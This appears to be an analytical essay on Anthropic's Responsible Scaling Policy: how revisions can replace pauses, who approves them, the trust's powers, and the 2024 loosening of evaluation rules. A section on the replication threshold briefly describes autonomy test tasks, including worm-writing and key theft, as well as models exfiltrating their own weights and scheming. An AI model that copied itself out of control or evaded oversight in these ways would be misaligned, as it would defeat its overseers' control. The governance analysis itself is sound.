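# Revising Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of pausing

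## How the policy works and what a revision can change

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy is a voluntary set of rules that covers only catastrophic risks. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined these as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Under the policy, protections should grow with a model's abilities, and the company should hold a model back when its protections lag behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's short account of the first version, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

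Anthropic also kept the power to rewrite the policy, and by July 2026 it had issued eight revisions. A revision is any change to the text that takes effect as a new numbered version. A loosening revision requires less of Anthropic than the text it replaces, and a tightening revision requires more. A single version can do both in different places. Because Anthropic can revise the policy, it may be able to change a requirement to stop instead of stopping.

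### Thresholds, safeguards and levels

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which Anthropic must adopt stronger protections, called required safeguards. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crossed a separate threshold, for AI research, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

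Anthropic sorts protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2, the level for Claude 2 and its contemporaries in 2023, includes training models to refuse harmful requests and securing them against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, is for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

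Each level has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard governs use of the model by customers and Anthropic's own staff. The security standard protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights has the model, and Anthropic noted in version 1.0 that the thief could almost certainly train away its built-in refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost. A threshold does not have to require both standards. In version 2.2, the weapons threshold required the ASL-3 deployment and security standards, while the research threshold required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

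These standards take substantial staff time, and Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. They were also unfinished. Version 2.2 set thresholds for ASL-4, but Anthropic had not yet defined most of what ASL-4 would contain. The company had acknowledged this problem in version 1.0, which compared the scheme to "building the airplane while flying it". The policy therefore had to allow some revision, so that Anthropic could write the higher levels before a model required them.

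### The rule, and four ways to avoid a pause

In version 1.0 Anthropic committed itself to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept the same structure in the language of thresholds and required safeguards. Write C for a model's capability, T for the threshold, A for the safeguards actually in place and S for the required standard. The rule is then:

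**If C ≥ T and A < S, Anthropic must pause.**

C and A are judgements, because no instrument measures them directly. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic had to make the case that a model's capability was far enough below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, decided whether A met S, so they could also avoid a pause by judging the safeguards sufficient, without changing the policy's text.

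"Pause" also covers several actions. Under version 1.0, if an evaluation gave a warning and the next level's security measures were not ready, Anthropic had to stop training and analyse the risk. If the model was close to the next level of danger, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

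Version 2.2 was gentler at the first step, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker to build but gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If such measures could not adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from use or, if security was the problem, delete the weights. It expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely. Anthropic also had to pause training of any new model at least as capable as the one that required ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Missing deployment safeguards did not stop training. Since developers usually intend each new model to be more capable than the last, a lasting security shortfall would have halted the company's main work.

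The rule has two conditions and a consequence, and a company that wants to avoid the consequence can act on any of them. (Lowering C, by withholding the model or substituting a weaker one, is no escape, because that is what the rule demands.)

**Anthropic can build the safeguards**, raising A until it meets S. This is the only way to avoid a pause while satisfying the rule as written, and it is what the policy was meant to encourage. In its account of the first version, Anthropic argued that the prospect of a pause would give it a direct incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow further scaling. But security engineering can take longer than training a model, so the company may still have to pause until the safeguards are ready.

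Anthropic can **redefine the threshold** T so that the same model falls below it. Changing the evaluations can have the same effect, because in practice they determine whether a model is treated as having reached T. Version 1.0 explicitly provided for one such change. It applied if an evaluation halted training and Anthropic then found that the evaluation had been too conservative and confirmed that the model neither posed nor was close to posing the risks of the next level. Anthropic then had to create new evaluations and update the policy before resuming training.

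Anthropic can **lower the standard** by leaving the threshold alone and requiring less protection once a model reaches it, for example by shortening the list of attackers that its security must withstand. The company's stated grounds for doing this widened over time. In version 1.0 it foresaw a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. To avoid a race to the bottom, it also ruled out measuring its models' danger against a baseline that included other companies' language models. By version 2.2 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would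 then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

Anthropic can keep the threshold and the description of adequate protection but delete the duty to stop when that protection is missing. Version 3.0 did most of this in February 2026, leaving a duty to delay only in certain scenarios that depend on what competitors do.

The last three are all revisions, so each can take effect as soon as the company approves and publishes a new text, whereas new safeguards have to be engineered first. A change to T or S leaves a rule that may still constrain a later model. If a revision removes the consequence, the threshold can still trigger reporting or guide planning, but crossing it no longer stops anything by itself.

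A company can still pause when its policy no longer requires it to. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company would strongly consider a pause even where the policy does not call for one, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced two steps of this kind. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was mainly to gain time to secure the weights and improve alignment work, and the company did not attribute it to a security incident.

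These are substantial steps, and they weaken any claim that Anthropic will slow down only if a rule forces it to, but they are voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. A company that pauses by choice also decides when the pause ends, whereas under versions 1.0 to 2.2 of the policy the end depended on meeting a standard published beforehand.

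### The versions so far

The table draws on the changelog in version 3.4 and the list of versions on Anthropic's website, where 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November 2026.

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets out AI Safety Levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Introduces capability thresholds and required safeguards; changes how Anthropic evaluates models |
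| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a second weapons threshold; splits the AI research threshold in two; changes the duty to define later levels in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Changes which insiders the ASL-3 Security Standard covers |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy; separates company plans from industry-wide recommendations; adds Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of risk |
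| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy does not cover |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic, a role in external review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; adjusts when Anthropic must analyse a single model's risks |
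| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; changes the coverage, internal sharing and redaction rules for Risk Reports |

Version 1.0 was in effect for almost thirteen months, while the five versions of 2026 all took effect within less than five months. Frequent revision alone is weak evidence of evasion, since several of these changes are procedural and version 3.2 added to the company's obligations.

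### Complying with a policy, keeping a promise and obeying a law

A company complies with its policy if its conduct matches the text in force at the time. Suppose a model crosses a threshold on Monday while the safeguards are inadequate, and a revision that removes the duty to pause takes effect on Tuesday. If Anthropic stops on Monday and starts again on Tuesday, it has complied throughout, although the safeguards are no better. Anthropic's compliance therefore doesn't show how valuable the earlier text was. It is harder to determine what that text bound Anthropic to do, given that Anthropic could replace it.

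On a narrow reading, the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to pause or to amend the policy through the proper procedure, which goes through the board of directors. The original document offers good support for this reading. Anthropic introduced its commitments as a framework that would "evolve over time" and described the process for updating them in the same pages as the duty to pause, so a close reader could not have taken the thresholds to be permanent.

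Yet Anthropic asked readers to rely on the policy as more than a procedure. It called the main ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the original policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and that sentence remained through version 2.2. This language would be odd if the company had meant only that it would stop unless it decided to change the rule.

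The reading that best fits version 1.0 lies between these. Anthropic promised a formal process for modifying the safety levels "in response to new information", and said it expected most updates to be incremental. It could also replace an over-conservative test, but only after a finding about the model's actual danger. Version 1.0 therefore left room to revise a requirement that had turned out to be mistaken, and gave much less support for revising one because it had become inconvenient. This interpretation is open to dispute because the wording is loose, and Anthropic did not commit to keeping updates incremental. By version 2.2, Anthropic had also given notice, in a footnote about competitors, that it might loosen requirements for a reason unrelated to error.

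Whether Anthropic has kept a promise therefore depends on what it led others to expect, and a revision cannot change that afterward. A revision also leaves the wording of Anthropic's other commitments unchanged. These include commitments it made to the White House in 2023 and under the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. Anthropic noted in version 2.2 that the RSP helped to satisfy both.

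Anthropic describes version 3.4 of the RSP as voluntary and handles its statutory duties, including those under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, in other documents. In July 2026, its page on voluntary commitments also named a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the RSP. Departing from the RSP is therefore not in itself a breach of a statute, and a revision may be lawful even if it disappoints everyone who relied on the old text. However, the voluntary label does not guarantee that a departure is lawful, because a law can attach consequences to what a company publishes about its own safety practices.

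## Who has to approve a revision

A revision of the RSP needs the support of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board of directors. Anthropic must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need the trustees' agreement. No regulator, government or outside expert has to approve the revision.

### From proposal to publication

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the RSO propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with the LTBT". Anthropic then publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog. Most of this procedure dates from the first version of the policy.

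| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | No named proposer | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO |
| Who approves | Board | Board | Board |
| Role of the LTBT | Consultation before the board approves | Consultation | Consultation |
| Publication | Before the change takes effect | Before the change takes effect | On or before the effective date |

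The differences are small, but two of them slightly favour the company's executives. Version 1.0 put the consultation before the board's approval, whereas the later wording leaves the order open. By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the clause also named the chief executive and the RSO as the people who propose changes. As the clause is worded, a director or trustee who wants a stricter policy has to persuade both of them to propose it.

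The clause's omissions matter more than these changes of wording. It has no waiting period, so Anthropic could approve a revision, publish it and rely on it on the same day. It doesn't require a supermajority, which suggests that an ordinary majority of the board is enough. It also doesn't require consent from anyone outside the company. The closest Anthropic came to requiring outside consent was its promise in version 1.0 to consult governments before loosening the policy in an extreme emergency.

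The clause also doesn't bar Anthropic from loosening the policy when a model is close to a capability threshold or has already crossed it. The same rules apply to loosening and tightening, and to small and large changes. Anthropic needed the same approvals to amend one footnote about insiders in May 2025 as to replace the whole policy in February 2026.

Anthropic has written a milder rule of this kind for a different document. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its protections. Anthropic says in the same version that it will "strive to avoid" making those goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. A company has the most reason to loosen a requirement when it cannot meet it, but the clause on changes to the RSP itself has no equivalent rule.

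Outsiders may not see a new text until the day it takes effect, so the procedure guarantees only the board and the LTBT a chance to object beforehand. How much protection this gives depends on what each can do with an objection.

### Consultation and consent

A revision needs the board's consent, so the board can block it. Anthropic must also consult the LTBT, but that requirement doesn't give the LTBT the power to block a revision. In the version 2.2 glossary, likewise, the board "approves the RSP", while the LTBT is an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

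This wording was probably deliberate, because version 3.4 requires the LTBT's approval elsewhere. When Anthropic selects outside experts to review a Risk Report, it must "consult with the Board and obtain the approval of the LTBT". The amendment clause reverses those roles, so the Board approves revisions and the LTBT is consulted but has no veto.

The clause also does not specify what consultation involves, including how long the trustees have to consider a draft. It does not require that they see the final text, that the board answer their objections, or that Anthropic publish their views. A month of argument that reshapes the proposal would satisfy the rule, but so would a short briefing on a settled decision.

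Consultation still gives trustees who do not work for Anthropic a reason to ask for an explanation. It also gives them advance notice of a change they might want the directors they elect to oppose.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors, which it does through a special share, called Class T, that carries no economic rights. This power has grown since Anthropic wrote the first RSP. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in October 2023, described a schedule under which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, rising to three as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. When version 1.0 appeared, the trustees therefore could not yet choose most of the people who approve revisions.

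Trustees who dislike a revision can replace the directors who voted for it, and the new directors can refuse similar proposals later. In the meantime the revision stays in force, and if the clause is read literally, even a board that wanted to restore the old text would need the chief executive and the RSO to propose it. The trustees have more influence before a vote, when directors know that the trust can remove them.

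The trustees may also get early warning of a revision. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation entitled them to advance notice of certain key board actions that might materially affect the business or its organisation. A sweeping revision of the RSP could qualify, though a change to a footnote probably would not. Notice would let the trustees object to a revision but not block it.

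In version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, the company's account of its own risks. The trustees can also approve the company's choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a lenient one. The review can be public or private. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved cannot have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Version 3.2 also made regular briefings to the trustees a formal requirement.

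An external review could expose a bad revision, but only after the revision had taken effect. Suppose Anthropic raised a threshold shortly before a model reached it, then reported that the model fell below the new threshold. The reviewer would see a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and could publish an objection to its reasoning. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of sending out a report, and it has said only that it will try to work toward finishing external reviews before the board and trustees consider the report.

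The trustees can block one decision. Normally the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report, decide what it means for development and deployment, and then send it to the board and the LTBT. But the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

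The trustees can reject a report that justifies proceeding by pointing to competitors. This is a substantial power, because that is the argument a company under competitive pressure would most naturally make. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which is accurate for these reports but not for revisions to the policy. The trustees cannot reject a new policy that no longer requires their approval for such reports. Their veto is itself a provision of the RSP, so the board could remove it by the ordinary procedure, after consulting them.

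### Settling a question without a revision

The RSO can settle some questions without the board by interpreting the existing text. Both version 2.2 and version 3.4 include "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" among the RSO's duties. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said that where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. The governance section of version 3.4 keeps this power but no longer mentions the aim of clarifying the wording.

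Any policy of this kind needs an interpreter because it can't cover every case, but the RSP depends on many words that reasonable people could apply differently. For example, the trustees can veto a Risk Report only if comparison with rivals played a "major role" in the decision. If the RSO judges that the comparison was a minor part of the argument, the chief executive and the RSO can approve the report on their own.

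Under Version 3.4, a report on a highly capable model must go to an outside reviewer if its public version is "significantly redacted". The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each decide that it is, so the LTBT's trustees can require this review without anyone else's agreement. They have no similar power to decide that a comparison with rivals has played a major role.

Anthropic's first year under the policy shows that whether a change requires a revision can depend on how the text is interpreted. Version 1.0 specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. In 2024 the company replaced them with other tasks without revising the policy. That October, Anthropic acknowledged that an ambiguity in the text could be read as requiring an update, and it listed the episode among a small number of cases in which it had fallen short of the full letter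 of its requirements. It also argued that the new tasks measured the intended ability better and that the risk was minimal. It resolved the ambiguity in version 2.0.

The substitution may well have improved the test, but the company acted on the convenient reading before the board approved wording that settled the point. Outsiders learned of the difference between text and practice only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

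Version 2.0 also ended the board's advance approval of evaluations. Under version 1.0, a change to a test could require the board's agreement. From October 2024, Anthropic let its staff choose the tests they used to show that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to realistically approve them beforehand.

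That reasoning is plausible, since directors who meet periodically would struggle to supervise the design of technical tests. But the change also shifted control. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO decided whether the evidence was good enough. They had to share their decision with the board and the LTBT before moving forward, but neither body had to approve it. The board still had to approve changes to a threshold, but no longer had to approve changes to how Anthropic measured a model against it.

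Employees and outside reviewers place some limits on how Anthropic can interpret the policy. Version 3.4 entitles at least 200 employees to read each final Risk Report without redactions. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and they must also be able to take complaints about the RSO to a board member. Anthropic also commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. These checks could catch an interpretation that the text plainly does not support. They are of little use against a revision, because employees and reviewers apply the new text once the board has approved it, and the annual review does not assess whether outcomes were good.

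Anthropic has sometimes revised the policy when interpretation would have been enough. Version 3.1 spelled out that the company is free to pause voluntarily. Anthropic said this was already true under version 3.0, but readers had pointed out that the wording could be clearer. An executive who wanted to hide changes would have had no reason to make that revision.

### Who elects the board

The board's consent is the strongest control in the procedure, so it matters who chooses the directors. Anthropic filed its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. According to the prospectus, the LTBT "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder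 matters, including the election of the other directors.

Public shareholders therefore have almost no influence over revisions. The RSP does not give them a vote on its contents, and they cannot elect directors against the founders' wishes. This prevents investors who want faster releases from installing a board that will loosen the policy, and also prevents those worried about catastrophic risk from installing one that will refuse to. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public's shares matter only if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, in which case the Class F votes follow the split among public shareholders. The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

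The trust's majority, four of seven board seats, is also less secure than it looks. One of the four seats is held by a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this seat and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. It can do the same if the trustees try to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

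The effect on a contested revision is a matter of counting. Suppose the founders' three directors support a loosening revision and the trust's three ordinary directors oppose it. If a simple majority decides, the designated director has the casting vote. The trustees cannot be sure of replacing that director, because the nominating committee may send the question to the employees. They can count on choosing three of the seven people who vote on a revision, and for the fourth they may need the staff on their side. (Directors are not delegates, of course, and may vote against the wishes of whoever elected them.)

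Employees therefore have an indirect role that the RSP doesn't mention. They cannot vote on a revision, but their vote on the designated director could decide whether the next one passes. The effect is hard to predict because many employees joined Anthropic for its stated concern for safety, and many of them also own shares that could lose value in a long pause.

Others can also override the trust more broadly, although not easily. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. However, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from before the offering, found no provision in the certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary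 stock required the trustees' consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The analysis also noted that the trust agreement, which might contain a way to dissolve the trust, was not public.

Passing an ordinary revision would not require overriding the trustees, because they cannot veto one. An override matters in a prolonged conflict, in which the trustees keep electing directors who refuse to loosen the policy and the founders want to break the deadlock. The possibility of an override might make trustees more cautious about starting that conflict.

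### How strong the check is

One reason to take the board seriously is its membership. In late October 2026, only two of its six members were company executives: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. The trust had elected three of the other four: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Their careers do not depend on Anthropic, so they are freer to refuse a proposal.

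Directors also have legal protection if they refuse to approve a revision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. As 凤凰网 notes, this status protects the board from investor lawsuits when it makes safety decisions for reasons other than shareholder value. A director who voted to keep an expensive requirement would be in a stronger legal position than a director of an ordinary company.

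This kind of check can also work without a refusal, because a chief executive who expects the board to reject a proposal will usually drop or soften it first. The trustees can exert similar pressure during consultation, because they elect most of the directors whose votes the chief executive needs. The company also used the revision procedure to give the trust more authority in version 3.2, which would be odd if the executives wanted to keep the trust weak.

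However, the people who propose revisions are close to the people who approve them. The chief executive proposes changes to a board that he sits on and his sister chairs. Both belong to the group of founders that controls the election of three directors. While one of the trust's seats was vacant, the board could split three to three, and loops reported in early October 2026 that the chief executive had the power to break a tie. Under that rule, he could have proposed a revision and then cast the deciding vote for it. loops predicted that Anthropic would amend its certificate again for the offering, so the rule may no longer apply.

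*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees are distinguished, but mostly in fields other than AI safety. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees arrived after Anthropic had replaced the duty to pause.

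This criticism has some force for technical revisions, where a trustee needs to understand how a changed definition will affect a particular model, but less for a simple question such as whether Anthropic should still have to stop when its protections are inadequate. A former central banker may be well prepared to ask why an institution wants to relax a rule just as it starts to constrain the institution.

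Another concern is whether the trustees are independent. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or make the trustees reluctant to oppose the founders. Frazier also knew of no explicit mandate requiring the board to be given the decision on whether to release a dangerous model.

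The Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, has a stronger formal power. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker contrasts this with November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. Even so, Anthropic's directors and trustees would also need staff support to sustain an unpopular refusal, and in one case would formally need staff votes.

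The public record does little to show whether the approval requirement is a real check. Anthropic's changelog covers all eight revisions up to version 3.4 and mentions none that the board or the LTBT refused, delayed or altered. It also doesn't record how directors voted or what the trustees advised. This is weak evidence either way, since a proposal that the board rejected would never have become a version for the changelog to list. Unless a director, a trustee or an employee describes what happened, outsiders cannot tell whether the board improved every draft or approved each one unchanged.

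## Changing evaluation rules and preparatory duties: October 2024 and March 2025

The first two revisions of the RSP kept the duty to pause but changed the tests that could trigger it. They also changed Anthropic's duty to prepare the next safety level before a model needed it. Anthropic loosened several of these rules soon after failing to meet them or shortly before they could apply.

### The replication threshold becomes a checkpoint

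Under version 1.0, a model qualified for ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks for measuring this ability, including writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended computers and building a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface to steal access keys. Each task was meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold by passing half the tasks. If the ASL-3 containment measures were not ready at that point, Anthropic had to pause training.

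In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic made this level of ability a "checkpoint", which a model reached when it could autonomously carry out a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks. Anthropic would then test the model for more advanced abilities, specify the next safeguards in more detail and publish an update on its progress. It would also "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic could satisfy that aim with its security unfinished, so reaching the old trigger no longer stopped training.

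For autonomy, the threshold that now counted was the new and much higher one for AI research. A model could cross it either by automating an entry-level researcher's work or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic measured this acceleration in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It estimated that the effective compute behind the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. An acceleration counted as dramatic if two years of such growth happened in one, an increase of 35² ≈ 1,000-fold.

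Anthropic explained that it had adopted the replication trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. Version 1.0 partly supports this explanation. Anthropic wrote that a model at the ASL-3 level would be unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. Anthropic worried mainly that someone else would steal the model.

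But Anthropic had deliberately set the trigger low, so that a model would reach it before becoming dangerous. Evidence that a model at the trigger level is not yet dangerous therefore doesn't show that the trigger was wrong. The changelog also reports only a change of belief, with no test results that an outsider could check.

A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted under the title of Anthropic's own announcement, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected that version 2.0 mentioned autonomous replication only in a parenthesis and did not address scheming or models copying themselves out of the company's control. This is slightly too harsh, because Anthropic did say it expected to require a strong case about models pursuing misaligned goals once a model crossed the AI research threshold. But the change moved that protection to a capability level much further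 beyond the models of the time.

### The shortfalls of the first year

Anthropic published version 2.0 together with a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. Besides the replacement of the placeholder tasks, Anthropic disclosed three shortfalls:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are methods for drawing out a model's full ability. The missing ones included chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step, and best-of-N, where testers take the best of several answers.
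- In one domain, the company had not designed its evaluations to establish the 6x safety buffer that version 1.0 called for.

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk and that its models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance.

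The flexibility came in the same places as the shortfalls. Version 2.0 extended the interval for testing improvements made after training from three months to six. Anthropic's reason was that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. This is plausible, and the company said it had used the three extra days to improve its elicitation. Still, a three-day delay is weak grounds for a three-month extension, and methods of improving a finished model had twice as long to accumulate before they forced a new assessment. (A fourfold increase in effective compute still required one, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could order one at any time.)

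The buffer was more important because it made periodic testing safe. Suppose a test triggers when a model reaches effective compute E, and the danger begins at 6E. A model that narrowly misses the trigger at one test can grow to about 4E before the next, still below the danger point by a factor of 1.5. If the danger instead begins at 3E, the same model can pass that point before the next test.

Anthropic kept the fourfold interval in version 2.0 but dropped the sixfold buffer. Instead, it had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques, and to forecast informally how further training would change the evaluation results. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Anthropic said it dropped the sixfold figure because the science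 of evaluations could not yet support confident predictions about a precise buffer.

That explanation is candid and supports the new rule, but it also shows a weakness in the old one. If Anthropic could not measure a 6x buffer, its 2023 promise of one gave less protection than readers would have assumed. The company chose to rely on judgement, but it could have tested more often or set its triggers lower, since uncertainty about a margin is ordinarily a reason to widen it.

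The change to elicitation was more mixed. Version 1.0 tied the effort to 1% of the cost of training. In version 2.0, Anthropic instead required itself to match what realistic attackers could do with tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and it began tracking the gaps it had found. Matching a real attacker's effort could be more demanding than meeting a fixed budget, but it is also harder for an outsider to check.

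Anthropic made similar changes to the ASL-3 safeguards. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to keep users' prompts and the models' responses for at least 30 days, and called for dozens of hours of expert attack testing on each dangerous topic. Version 2.0 referred to "any necessary retention of logs" and set no number of hours. Anthropic also dropped the ASL-2 requirement to guard against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its responses. ASL-2 then applied to all of Anthropic's models, and the company reasoned that models at that level did not yet have dangerous abilities worth copying.

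Anthropic's May 2024 post *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company tried to specify worrying test results in advance because clear commitments "help avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards". It conceded that the resulting thresholds might be crude. Five months later, Anthropic gave up much of that precision in Version 2.0 of the policy. Anthropic had used the old numbers to find that it was three days late and that it had not designed some of its tests to establish a 6x buffer. Version 2.0 set no figure for the buffer, so the same gap in the tests might not have counted as a shortfall.

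Version 2.0 was nevertheless stricter in one important respect, because it required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. The company applied this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections before determining whether the model needed them. A fixed test might have led to the same result, but the rule on uncertainty required stronger protections even without a clear finding that the model had reached the threshold.

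### The promise to define ASL-4 in advance

Version 1.0 left ASL-4 undefined, but Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 evaluations "before we first train ASL-3 models", meaning before it continued training past the point where an ASL-3 evaluation triggered. It would do the same for ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on, so the company would know what the next danger looked like before it built a model that might approach it.

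This duty could lead to a pause in two ways. Anthropic listed the definition of ASL-4 capabilities and warning signs among the containment measures for ASL-3, and a model close to the ASL-3 level could not continue training until those measures were in place. Failing to define ASL-4 could therefore stop training even if all the security measures were ready. Once the evaluations existed, they could also lead to a later pause, because Anthropic had to stop training if it detected ASL-4 warning signs before the matching protections were ready.

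Anthropic restated the duty several times before ending it, and the wording changed each time.

| Text | What Anthropic had to prepare | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | A definition of ASL-4 capabilities and evaluations for their warning signs | Before training past an ASL-3 trigger |
| *Reflections* post, May 2024 | A published list of capabilities too dangerous for ASL-3, for which it would have to build evaluations | Before any activity that required ASL-3 |
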